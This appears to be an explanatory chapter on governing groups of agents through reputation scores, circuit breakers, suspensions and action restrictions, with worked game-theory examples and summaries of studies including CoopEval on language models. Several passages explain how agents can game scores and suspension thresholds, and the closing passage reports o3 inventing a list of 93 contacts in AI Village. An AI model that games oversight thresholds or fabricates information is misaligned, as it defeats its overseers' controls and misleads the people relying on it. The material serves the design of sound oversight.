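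Agents that carry out the threat anyway spread bad records. Suppose that all agents try to follow the rule but that a share e of intended donations fails by accident. An agent gets a bad record if it refuses a partner known to be bad or if its donation fails, so in the long run the share of agents with bad records, x, satisfies

x = qx + e(1 − qx).

With e at 1 per cent and q at 0.9, about 9 per cent of the agents have a bad record at any time, although no agent meant to exploit another. If q is 1, half of the agents have a bad record after 69 rounds, and eventually all of them do. Perfect information makes image scoring worse in this case, because a chain of refusals ends only when an agent helps a partner whose bad record it doesn't know about.

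A standing rule repairs this by also taking the recipient's record into account. An agent that refuses a bad partner keeps its good record.

| The agent | Record under image scoring | Record under a standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a good partner | Good | Good |
| Defects against a good partner | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperates with a bad partner | Good | Good |
| Defects against a bad partner | Bad | Good |

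In the example, only failed donations to good partners now produce bad records, and about 1 per cent of agents have a bad record at any time. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* cites an earlier analysis that also found that, when agents make errors, other strategies can invade a population of image scorers, while standing can resist them. The paper also describes a comparison of many such rules, which identified the "leading eight" that strongly support indirect reciprocity.

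A good rule must also let agents recover from a bad record, but only by cooperating. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) models agents that give in some rounds and receive in others. A bad agent needs on average 2/(A + P) rounds to regain a good record, where A is the chance that its own action towards a good partner restores the record and P is the chance that being refused does. If cooperation always restores the record and neither defection nor being refused does, a cooperating agent recovers in 2 rounds on average and a defecting one never recovers. Raising P to one half cuts the cooperating agent's recovery to 1.3 rounds, but also lets the defecting agent recover in 4 rounds without cooperating.

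Standing rules need more information than image scoring. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer must know the record of the agent who was refused, which depends on the records of that agent's earlier partners. People may not use this extra information. Tewolde and colleagues cite experiments in which rules based only on a partner's own actions explained human behaviour better than standing rules did.

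### When observers disagree

Even when everyone has the same opinion of each agent, as we have assumed so far, any errors in the public record limit how much it deters defection. If the governor enters the wrong mark with probability μ, cooperating raises the chance of a good mark from μ to 1 − μ, a difference of 1 − 2μ. This difference replaces q, so μ must be below one quarter in the example.

Private opinions are more fragile. Suppose that A, B and D follow a standing rule, and A alone mistakes D's cooperation for defection. A then refuses to help D, believing this is justified. B still thinks well of D, so B sees A's refusal as an unprovoked defection and marks A as bad. When B next refuses to help A, anyone who shares A's view will mark B as bad. One misperception has led to disagreement about several agents, although nobody intended to exploit anyone.

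In *Indirect Reciprocity with Private, Noisy, and Incomplete Information*, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight norms become unstable when observers misperceive actions, and that cooperation can fall considerably even if one of the eight becomes common. Schmid and colleagues (2023) responded in *Quantitative Assessment Can Stabilize Indirect Reciprocity under Imperfect Information* by replacing the labels good and bad with graded scores. A single misperception then rarely moved a partner's score across the threshold for cooperation, and four of the eight norms remained robust.

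A governor can avoid the disagreement by publishing one score for each agent, but this helps only with conduct that somebody observes. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models agents that meet sometimes in public and sometimes in private, where others are less likely to see what they do. If an act enters the record with probability p, cooperating is worthwhile only if pq > c/b. In the example, a payoff-seeking agent whose public record everyone knows would still defect in any meeting where the chance of being observed is less than one half.

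### Three ways to use a score

Researchers use the word "reputation" for scores that have quite different effects on an agent.

In indirect reciprocity, an agent's score affects the agent only through its partners. The agent loses the benefit b when they refuse to cooperate, so the score has no effect if they ignore it or respond to it badly.

An agent's reputation score can also be part of its payoff. In SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt multiply a reputation term by a weight, which ranges from 1 to 2.5 across their scenarios, and add the result to what the agent earns. The agent gains from a good score even if no partner ever looks at it. This is in effect a subsidy for good conduct, or a tax on bad conduct, and it deters bad conduct under the same conditions as a corrective tax. It also makes welfare harder to measure, because when welfare is the sum of such payoffs, it can rise with the scores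 even if no agent has produced more.

Finally, a governor can act on the score itself, for example by fining, suspending or disempowering agents with low scores. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes robots that vote on reports using reputation tokens. After each vote, the robots that supported the winning outcome gain tokens relative to those that opposed it, which gives them more weight in the next vote. This protects later votes if honest robots hold most of the voting power. If they don't, the rule takes tokens from them, because it rewards agreement with the majority rather than accuracy.

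### How quickly a score responds

Many reputation scores are running averages. Consider a score that starts at 1.0 and follows the rule

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Suppose that partners cooperate only with agents that score at least 0.5. After n defections in a row the score is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.53 after six defections and 0.48 after seven. An agent with a perfect record can therefore defect seven times before anyone reacts.

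This delay makes deterrence harder. With c = 1 and b = 2, an agent that always defects receives 2 per round for seven rounds and then nothing. Always cooperating is better only if δ⁷ is at least one half, so δ must be at least 0.91, compared with 0.5 if partners react at once.

Even very patient agents can do better than always cooperating. An agent that defects in every third round never scores below 0.63, so it keeps all its partners and saves c each time it defects. No value of δ prevents this, because the agent never loses anything by defecting. When the threshold applies to an average, an agent that knows the threshold can defect at a steady rate without falling below it.

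The governor could give more weight to the latest outcome so that the score responds faster to defection, but the score would then also respond faster to mistakes. With a weight of 0.3, two defections in a row lower the score from 1.0 to 0.49, and two wrong marks in a row do the same to an honest agent's score. If 5 per cent of marks are wrong, the probability that any two consecutive marks are both wrong is 1 in 400, while seven wrong marks in a row are almost impossible.

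The score can instead enter the payoff directly, under the same update rule. One act of cooperation raises the score by 0.1 compared with defection, and the difference shrinks by a tenth in each later round. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the bonuses add up to 0.1w/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.53w, where w is the weight of the score in the payoff. They cover the cost of cooperating once w exceeds 1.9. There is no threshold, so an agent cannot gain by cooperating just often enough to stay above one and defecting the rest of the time.

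### Letting old conduct count for less

A running average changes only when an agent acts, because it replaces old conduct with new conduct. Reputation decay shrinks the score as time passes, even if the agent does nothing. SWARM multiplies a score r by λ at the end of each epoch, a block of simulated steps. Most scenarios use λ = 0.95, which halves a score in about 14 epochs. The strictest scenario uses 0.85, which halves it in about four.

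Aiersilan and Savitt use decay to keep agents from relying on past good conduct. Suppose an agent gains one point in each epoch in which it behaves well and loses one in each epoch in which it behaves badly. Without decay, a hundred good epochs earn it enough credit to misbehave for the next hundred before its score falls to zero. With a decay factor of λ = 0.95, the score cannot exceed 20 however long the agent behaves well, and misbehaviour uses up this credit in 14 epochs. With λ = 0.85, the maximum is 6.7 and the credit lasts five epochs.

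Decay also reduces old penalties if scores can be negative. An agent at −10 that does nothing for 14 epochs returns to about −5, which helps a defector that waits as much as an agent that made a mistake. If zero is the lowest score, decay can only lower scores, so a penalized agent can't recover by waiting.

Decay also hurts honest agents. An honest supplier with 20 points that stops trading for 14 epochs comes back with fewer than 10. An honest agent that keeps trading still loses much of its lead over newer agents, so it has less reason to build a long record. In the SWARM simulations, whose agents mostly follow scripts, welfare was highest without decay.

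A governor can also delete old conduct after a fixed number of rounds, but deleting it too soon removes the deterrent to defection. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, an agent gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 in each later round of mutual defection. Suppose partners punish a defection only while they can see it. With δ = 0.8, a three-round window makes the expected loss 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, which is more than the gain and so deters defection. A one-round window makes the expected loss 0.8, which is too small to deter it.

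### Who writes the record

A record of past conduct depends on people being willing to report it. Nesterov (2023), in *Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation*, describes experiments in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners and could report what a partner had done. The first set varied whether a report cost money and whether it reached only the partner's next opponent or all future opponents. When reports were free, most participants made them and groups cooperated. When reports cost money, participants rarely made them, and cooperation failed to take hold if each report reached only the next opponent. Groups could still build up cooperation if reports stayed on a public record, because even rare reports accumulated.

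Reporting is therefore itself a public good, because the reporter bears the cost and later partners benefit. A second set of experiments tested costly ratings and written reviews. Both raised cooperation above the baseline, and reviews raised it significantly more than ratings alone. The reports in the first set were truthful by design, so its results do not show how well a reputation system works when reporters lie.

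False ratings can defeat the running average described above. Suppose an agent collects two false good ratings from an accomplice after each defection against an outsider. Its score matches that of an agent that defects every third time, so the score stays above 0.63 even though the agent never cooperates with an outsider. The governor could charge each party a fee for every rated transaction. Defecting saves the agent 1, so the fee must exceed 0.5 to make two false ratings too expensive. An honest trader gains 1 from each exchange and would lose more than half of that to the fee.

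The governor could instead give more weight to ratings from agents with high scores. Ratings from new accomplices would then count for little, but so would complaints from newcomers, and established agents could therefore exploit newcomers with less risk. Competitors also have a reason to submit false bad ratings, because seven in a row would push an agent with a perfect score below 0.5.

### Discarded identities and newcomers

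An agent with a bad record may be able to discard it and return under a new name. If partners treat newcomers as good, the agent can defect in every round, receive 2 each time and never be refused. Even an accurate record then deters nobody. Each remedy makes honest newcomers worse off.

An entry fee F makes a new name expensive. A defector saves c now but must pay F again in the next round, so the fee deters defection if δF ≥ c. At δ = 0.9, the fee must be at least 1.11, which an honest entrant can afford because it expects to earn 10 in total. At δ = 0.5, the fee must be at least 2, which is all an honest entrant expects to earn. The fee therefore excludes agents that come for only a few exchanges.

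Probation, in which established agents withhold help from a newcomer until it has cooperated once, works without a payment to the governor. A newcomer gets −1 in its first round instead of 1. An honest entrant takes this loss once, while a defector takes it every time it changes its name. Probation needs a standing rule so that refusing a newcomer doesn't damage an established agent's record. It also needs some agents to start with good records, because if everyone on a new platform is on probation, all of them will refuse to help each other.

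A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest agents, who lose only the use of the money. SWARM includes a version in which agents must put down a minimum stake and lose part of it for violations. However, agents that cannot raise the deposit cannot enter. The governor could also tie each name to a verified person or firm. This prevents agents from cheaply replacing their names, but it reduces privacy and shuts out those who cannot prove who they are.

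### CoopEval: reputation compared with three alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models cooperate when they can see each other's histories, and compared this with three other mechanisms. They used four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are those of the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, plus 1 point for each player in every outcome.
- In the public goods game, three players each have one unit, and each unit contributed returns 0.5 to everyone.
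- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each choose a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise the lower player gets the lower number plus 2, and the higher player gets the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by undercutting the other slightly, until both choose 2.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides without seeing this choice whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If the first invests and the second keeps the returns, they get 0 and 20.

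The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Each prompt told the model to maximise its own points. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, was the only one that cooperated regularly without a mechanism. It cooperated about half the time in every game except public goods.

Under repetition, the same players met in every round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player met random new partners and saw what they had done in recent rounds. The Reputation− version showed only the partner's own interactions. Reputation+ also showed those of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners in turn, which is information that a standing rule needs. The prompts gave an 80 per cent chance of another round, but the researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later rounds less weight, so that chance endings did not distort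 the averages.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the group voted on which to use. A mediator acts for the players that delegate to it, for example by cooperating if both delegate and defecting if only one does. A contract sets payments between the players based on their actions and takes effect only if everyone signs. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma must pay its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. Such a contract works like a corrective tax, except that the money goes to the victim and the players agree to it themselves.

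The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column gives the average after selection by replicator dynamics.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
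| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did worse than the other mechanisms in every game, recovering two thirds of the possible gain in the trust game and none in the traveller's dilemma. The researchers left reputation out of the selection results because they could not sensibly construct the required competition between models when partners kept changing. The other mechanisms improved greatly under selection, but it is not known whether reputation would have improved too.

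Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation if future rounds are likely enough, so the theory does not explain the ranking. For Reputation+, the proof uses a strict standing rule, under which an agent that defects against a good partner never regains its good label. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the models may not reach the cooperative one.

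Their behaviour shows why many did not. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, so many records were bad from the start. Models then defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Surprisingly, they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires. If the agents could have discarded their identities, even cooperators might have gained by doing so.

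The longer histories in Reputation+ did not help. Most of the gap between the two versions comes from the trust game, and the paper suggests that the models handled long histories badly. In its prisoner's dilemma tests, average payoffs under Reputation− fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent, although a longer future should favour cooperation. Part of this fall could come from how the average weights each round. The first round makes up about 30 per cent of the average when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, but little more than 10 per cent when it is 90. If cooperation declines over time, the average therefore falls even if the models behave the same way in both settings.

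Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that CoopEval compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The models could vote on a contract or a mediator, but they had no way to agree on how to interpret a history. They would not need to if a platform published a simple label under a stated standing rule, which CoopEval did not test. Contracts also require someone who can enforce payments, whereas a record only requires someone to publish it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against giving language models raw histories than against reputation scores in general.

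### Learning agents and the value of a score

Reinforcement learners face a harder version of the same problem, because they must learn from their rewards that a score is informative. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski tested this at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Ten agents, each trained to maximise its own reward, gathered apples on a grid. Apples regrew faster where others remained nearby, so an agent that took the last apple in an area harmed everyone. Agents could also "tag" a competitor to disable it for 25 steps.

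The researchers gave each agent a score that other agents could see when that agent was in view. The score fell when the agent harvested an apple or tagged another agent, and rose when it passed an apple by. Harvesting or passing by an isolated apple changed the score more. The score was not part of the agents' rewards. The researchers hoped that agents would learn to tag those that overharvested, and that overharvesting would then no longer benefit an agent.

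They ran one trial without tagging or scores, one with tagging only and one with both. Adding scores to tagging slightly reduced the rate of tagging but had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality. Agents showed no clear tendency to tag greedy harvesters more often than others. The scoring rule may have been part of the problem, because an agent could get a bad score for tagging even though tagging raised the group's total rewards in this environment, while making harvesting less sustainable. With one trial per condition, small effects would be hard to distinguish from chance.

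*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) had more success with learning agents in the donation game under image scoring. Its agents started out defecting against everyone and learned to cooperate with partners in good standing. However, the researchers had programmed every agent to always defect against partners with a bad record, so a bad score lowered an agent's payoff from the first round and agents had a reason to avoid one. In the apple-gathering experiment, agents had to learn both to respond to scores and to protect their own. Neither habit increases an agent's reward until the other is common, so a group of learners can ignore a public score indefinitely, even when all of them would earn more by using it.

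## Circuit breakers: automatic suspension of agents that misbehave

A circuit breaker suspends an agent or halts the whole system regardless of how other agents respond, whereas a bad reputation score has no effect if other agents ignore it. The trigger might be an agent's reputation score, the number of complaints against that agent, or the combined rate at which agents use up a shared resource.

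### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Circuit breakers are named after the electrical switch that cuts off a current before the wiring overheats. Stock markets adopted the idea after Black Monday in 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 20 per cent. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the current US rule. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Between 1988 and the start of 2020, the US market hit a threshold only once, in October 1997. It then hit one four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

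Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as the standard tool against market runs, which resemble bank runs. Investors sell because they expect others to sell, and the price keeps falling. A trading halt gives them time to find out whether there is any other reason to sell.

Investors who see a halt coming may hurry to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a model that compares a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. Investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt, so holding shares becomes riskier as the halt approaches. Some sell early, and the price must fall further to attract buyers, which brings the threshold closer. The paper also examines trades in S&P 500 futures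 from 2013 to 2020 and finds that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, as the model predicts. Steep falls tend to be volatile even when no halt is near, so the cause is hard to isolate.

China introduced a market-wide trading halt with a 5 per cent threshold in January 2016 and quickly abolished it after it was triggered on two of the first four days. In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) found a magnet effect in both the market index and individual stocks. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to its volatility. Both studies are based on very few halts.

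An approaching halt can speed up selling, but this magnet effect does not always appear. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examines 3,271 brief trading interruptions on two European venues. As prices approached the threshold, trading activity and volatility gradually declined, and falling prices began to recover. The trade publication Global Trading reports that researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry association, also found no sign of the effect before market-wide halts. Brief interruptions may give investors less reason to rush than long ones, but this would not explain the disagreement about market-wide halts.

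A version of the magnet effect can arise in the repeated public goods game. Suppose all four agents play grim trigger with a discount factor of 0.9, and a permanent halt of the whole system will start before the next round with probability h. The next round's weight falls to 0.9(1 − h). Grim trigger sustains cooperation only if this weight is at least 0.5, so agents do better by free-riding once h exceeds 44 per cent. If free-riding also moves the quantity that the breaker monitors towards its threshold, agents that expect a halt make one more likely.

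### Stopping everyone or stopping one agent

A system-wide halt stops every agent, including those that did nothing wrong. A suspension excludes one agent for a limited time, and permanent exclusion removes it for good. Under graduated sanctions, each repeat offence brings a longer suspension.

The public goods game shows how much is lost when every agent is suspended. Suppose a suspended agent keeps its 10 units each round but receives nothing from the pot, which the other three agents share.

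| Situation in one round | The offender | Each other agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| System-wide halt | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Suspension of the offender | 10 | 16 | 58 |

The offender loses 6 per round under either measure, so both deter it equally well, but the other three agents also lose a total of 18 under a system-wide halt. The halt is therefore more useful when the governor cannot identify the offender, or when the harm spreads before the governor can do so.

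In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues used the name "circuit breakers" for a technique that trains a language model so that its internal representations no longer lead to harmful output. This technique changes what happens inside one model and does not suspend any agent.

### When the threat of suspension deters

Suppose that everyone contributes and one agent considers free-riding for a single round. It would gain 6. With probability q, the governor detects this and suspends the agent for the next L rounds, each of which costs it 6. After that it returns and everyone contributes again. Free-riding does not pay if

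6 ≤ q × 6 × (δ + δ² + … + δᴸ),

which simplifies to

δ + δ² + … + δᴸ ≥ 1/q.

With δ = 0.9, the sum is 0.9 for a suspension of one round, 1.71 for two and 2.44 for three. If the governor detects half of all free-riding, the sum must be at least 2, so three rounds are enough. Lower detection rates require much longer suspensions:

| Chance of detection (q) | Sum required | Shortest suspension that deters at δ = 0.9 |
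|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 rounds |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 rounds |
| 0.125 | 8 | 21 rounds |
| 0.1 | 10 | None |

At a detection rate of 10 per cent, no suspension deters free-riding, not even a permanent one, because the sum never exceeds 9. Only better detection can then make suspension work. Less patient agents also require longer suspensions. At q = 0.5, deterring an agent with δ = 0.7 takes a suspension of six rounds instead of three, and an agent with δ below two thirds will free-ride however long the suspension is.

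The result depends heavily on what an agent can earn while suspended. If it also loses the use of its 10 units, it loses 16 per suspended round, and one round is enough at q = 0.5. If it can earn 14 on another platform, it loses only 2 per round, and the suspension must last 11 rounds. If it still benefits from the public good while suspended, it gets 22 per round, as a free-rider does, so suspension rewards the offence.

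An agent that can discard its identity may be able to cut its suspension short. If it returns under a new name after one round, it loses only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so free-riding still leaves it better off even if the governor detects every case. Suspension also does little to deter an agent that was about to leave.

The governor must also be willing to carry out the threat. Once an agent has free-ridden, suspending it lowers the group's total by 6 each round, so a governor that decides case by case may prefer to pardon an agent that would cooperate again. If agents expect a pardon, the threat no longer deters them. An automatic rule avoids this problem as long as the governor cannot override it.

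### False suspensions

A circuit breaker responds to measurements, and honest agents sometimes have bad outcomes too. A delivery may fail by accident, or a partner may file a false complaint. Suppose the governor wrongly suspends a contributor with probability f in each round, while the other three agents always contribute. The condition for deterrence becomes

δ + δ² + … + δᴸ ≥ 1/(q − 2f).

In this example, the error rate f weakens deterrence in two ways. Free-riding raises the risk of suspension only from f to q, and an agent that expects to be suspended by mistake in future loses less from a suspension now. With q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the sum must be at least 2.5, so the suspension must last four rounds instead of three. If f reaches 0.25, no suspension deters free-riding.

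The governor can reduce errors by waiting for several bad outcomes before it suspends anyone. Suppose it reviews each agent after ten interactions. An honest agent has a bad outcome 10 per cent of the time, an occasional offender 20 per cent of the time and a frequent offender half the time. If outcomes are independent, the binomial distribution gives the share of each group that the governor suspends:

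| Bad outcomes that trigger suspension | Honest agents (10% bad) | Occasional offenders (20% bad) | Frequent offenders (50% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7% | 32% | 95% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 12% | 83% |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 3% | 62% |

A threshold of three catches about 95 per cent of frequent offenders but also suspends 7 per cent of honest agents. A threshold of five suspends almost no honest agents but misses about 97 per cent of occasional offenders. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because the outcomes of honest agents and occasional offenders overlap too much over ten interactions.

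Even a small error rate can do considerable harm when most agents are honest. In a population of 95 honest agents and 5 frequent offenders, a threshold of three suspends an average of 6.7 honest agents and 4.7 offenders, so most suspended agents are honest. Over ten such reviews, about 52 per cent of honest agents would be suspended at least once, compared with about 1.6 per cent under a threshold of five.

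Longer records distinguish offenders from honest agents more reliably. If the governor waits for 100 interactions and suspends agents with at least 15 bad outcomes, it still suspends about 7 per cent of honest agents but catches 92 per cent of occasional offenders, up from 32 per cent with the shorter record. But by then the average occasional offender has caused 20 bad outcomes. A governor could use a short record to stop frequent offenders quickly and a longer one to catch occasional ones.

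A suitable threshold also depends on how much the measured quantity varies when nothing is wrong. According to Vereckey, the finance professor Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect model, recommends wider limits in markets where fundamental news moves prices more, such as China's. He also recommends looking for direct evidence of market malfunction, not just at price. In March 2020, he saw no obvious signs of malfunction as the US market approached its trading halts. For agents, this would mean checking for evidence of harm before treating an unusual measurement as misconduct.

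### Staying just below the threshold

As with a reputation score, an agent can misbehave at a rate that never crosses the threshold. If a rule suspends agents after three bad outcomes in ten, an agent that never makes mistakes can free-ride twice in every ten rounds and gain 12, no matter how long the suspension lasts.

Mistakes make free-riding riskier. An agent whose honest interactions go wrong 10 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent risk of suspension if it never free-rides, 23 per cent if it free-rides once and 57 per cent if it free-rides twice. But an agent that can see its record can time its offences. If the count restarts after every ten interactions, about 77 per cent of agents that act honestly in the first nine will have at most one bad outcome, and could free-ride on the tenth without being suspended.

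To stop agents from gaming a circuit breaker, the governor can keep its threshold secret, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for breakers that protect shared resources. But learning agents may discover the threshold by trial and error, and a suspended agent cannot easily challenge a rule it does not know. The governor could announce that bad conduct leads to suspension, and for how long, but keep the exact trigger secret. It is unclear how much secrecy helps in practice. Clapham found no magnet effect whether or not traders knew the limits, so his data cannot show whether hiding the limits would have prevented one.

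Another option is to suspend agents with a probability of one half after each bad outcome, so that free-riding is never safe. Then q is 0.5 and, because honest agents have bad outcomes 10 per cent of the time, f is 0.05. A four-round suspension is enough to deter free-riding, but an honest agent would be suspended after every 20 active rounds on average and spend a sixth of its time suspended. If the governor instead reviews agents every ten rounds with a threshold of three, the same four-round suspension takes up only about 3 per cent of an honest agent's time.

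### Graduated exclusion in a survival game

Exclusion can hurt the group as well as the offender if the group needs everyone's help. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues studied this problem with a simulation in *Incentivising Participation With Exclusionary Sanctions (Full)*, presented at the 2023 COINE workshop on multi-agent governance. Their 90 agents had to fight through up to 60 levels, each with a stronger enemy. An agent could attack, defend or cower. Cowering let it recover a little health and stamina but left more of the fighting to others.

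After each victory, the agents divided weapons, shields and potions, but there were too few for everyone. They also elected a chair and voted on a rule for who had to fight. The chair could exclude rule-breakers from the loot for a number of levels. Exclusion kept weapons from agents that might not use them, but it also left fewer agents equipped to fight.

Blackledge and colleagues compared three exclusion schemes. Fixed exclusion always lasted the same number of levels. Dynamic exclusion could be one level longer for an unusually healthy offender and one level shorter for an unusually weak one. Graduated exclusion grew by one level with each repeat offence, up to a maximum. The researchers ran 30 simulations for each setting and measured the average level the group reached.

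Fixed exclusions worked best when they lasted four levels. With no exclusion, unreliable agents took weapons and wasted them. The group did about as badly with exclusions of seven levels or more, because too few agents had adequate equipment. These results assume that a new chair enforces the previous chair's exclusions. When new chairs cancelled them, the best length was two levels, and long exclusions did less harm because they often ended early.

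Dynamic exclusion also worked best when it started at four levels, or at one if new chairs cancelled old exclusions. It improved on fixed exclusion mainly when the starting length was short. Under graduated exclusion, the group's performance rose until the maximum exclusion reached five levels. Raising the maximum further had little effect because agents rarely offended often enough to reach it. An agent would already have served exclusions of one, two, three and four levels before receiving one of five, and it could collect equipment between them.

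All three schemes did equally well at their best settings, although Blackledge and colleagues conclude in their abstract that graduated sanctions outperform the alternatives. The advantage of graduated exclusion is that setting the maximum length too high does little harm, which matters to a governor that cannot run trials to find the best length. Graduated exclusion also fits Ostrom's finding that lasting institutions punish first offences lightly. Blackledge and colleagues did not test permanent exclusion or any length above ten levels.

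The simulation provides less evidence about deterrence. Blackledge and colleagues attribute their results mostly to who received the weapons, and only suggest that graduated exclusion may also have encouraged agents to take part. The group's survival could therefore have improved even if no agent changed its behaviour.

Graduated suspensions may deter too little at first, as the public goods game illustrates. Suppose a suspension lasts one round for the first detected offence, two for the second and three from then on, with δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5. Only the three-round suspension is long enough to deter free-riding, so a payoff-seeking agent will free-ride until the governor has caught it twice, which takes four offences on average. But an honest agent that the governor suspends by mistake loses only 5.4 the first time, compared with 14.6 under a fixed three-round suspension.

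Honest agents will still reach the longest suspension eventually if the governor keeps every offence on record. Letting old offences expire prevents this but, like reputation decay, also helps an offender that waits for its record to clear.

### Restricting actions instead of agents

Suspension takes away all of an agent's options, even if only one of them causes harm. A governor could instead block only the harmful action. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Mannheim, develops this approach. In its framework, a governor observes the system and decides which actions are currently available, and the agents choose freely among them.

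His main illustration is Braess's paradox, in which closing a road makes traffic faster. Suppose ten drivers travel from one town to another, and each of two routes has a narrow road and a wide one. The narrow road takes one minute for every driver on it, and the wide road always takes 12 minutes. If five drivers use each route, every trip takes 5 + 12 = 17 minutes. Now suppose a shortcut that takes no time connects the two narrow roads. Each narrow road takes at most 10 minutes, so every driver prefers the narrow roads to the wide ones. All ten use both narrow roads, and every trip takes 20 minutes. Closing the shortcut saves each driver 3 minutes.

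A toll could also keep drivers off the shortcut. When drivers are evenly split between the two original routes, one who switches to the shortcut gets there in 11 minutes instead of 17, so the toll must be more than each driver would pay to save six minutes. Setting it therefore requires the governor to know how much drivers value their time, while closing the road does not. Oesterle similarly argues that using rewards and penalties in general means assuming that a governor can compare the agents' payoffs and has unlimited means to change them. A restriction also works on scripted agents, which ignore penalties.

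Restrictions also have drawbacks. A driver with an emergency might be willing to pay a toll, but cannot use a closed road. The governor must also be able to block an action before an agent takes it, whereas it can impose a fine or a suspension afterwards. Oesterle does not expect an efficient way to find the best restrictions in general, so he develops learning methods for particular classes of the problem. He reports that restrictions significantly increased welfare compared with no restrictions, and he also compares their effectiveness and fairness with those of changing the agents' rewards.

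A minimum contribution is one such restriction in the public goods game. If agents must contribute at least 8 of their 10 units, a free-rider gains at most 1.2 instead of 6. The free-rider also stays in the group and keeps contributing, which it would not do if suspended.

### Automatic stops across organisations

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute define a circuit breaker as an automated halt, triggered when thresholds are crossed, that limits the consequences of a failure. The definition covers limits on a single agent as well as pauses of a whole market. Their August 2026 report, written for the Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents options for controlling AI agents and explicitly makes no policy recommendations.

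For a single agent, the report suggests hard limits on how fast it acts, its total resource use and how often it calls external tools, though it notes that the right thresholds are hard to determine. Stopping one agent may also leave others running on its behalf, so the report suggests shutting down any sub-agents it has launched as well, and giving sub-agents time limits in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach them.

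For a shared resource such as water or computing capacity, Reid and colleagues propose slowing agents down as total use crosses successive thresholds, and eventually pausing all of them. This resembles graduated sanctions, except that the response depends on the group's total use instead of one agent's history, so an agent that uses little may lose access because others used too much. Reid and colleagues also suggest tiered circuit breakers for cases where many agents react to the same signal at once, such as shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest supplier and drive up its price.

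Another example is an online marketplace where sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high without communicating. If the marketplace detects matching price rises, an automatic circuit breaker suspends the agents involved. But honest sellers may also raise prices together when their costs rise, so matching price rises alone are weak evidence of collusion. The circuit breaker may therefore suspend honest sellers' agents, because it acts before anyone has time to examine the cause.

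Reid and colleagues class circuit breakers as recovery controls, which limit damage after something has gone wrong. The researchers do not rely on deterrence because they regard agents' identities as transient and think threats such as dismissal do not apply to agents. A suspension can still deter a payoff-seeking agent that cannot change its name.

A governor can also exclude an agent only from systems under its authority. The report cites AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Its operators banned OpenAI's o3 model only after it had spread false information for months. In one incident in 2025, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and four agents spent four days looking for it. The ban applied only to the operators' own platform.

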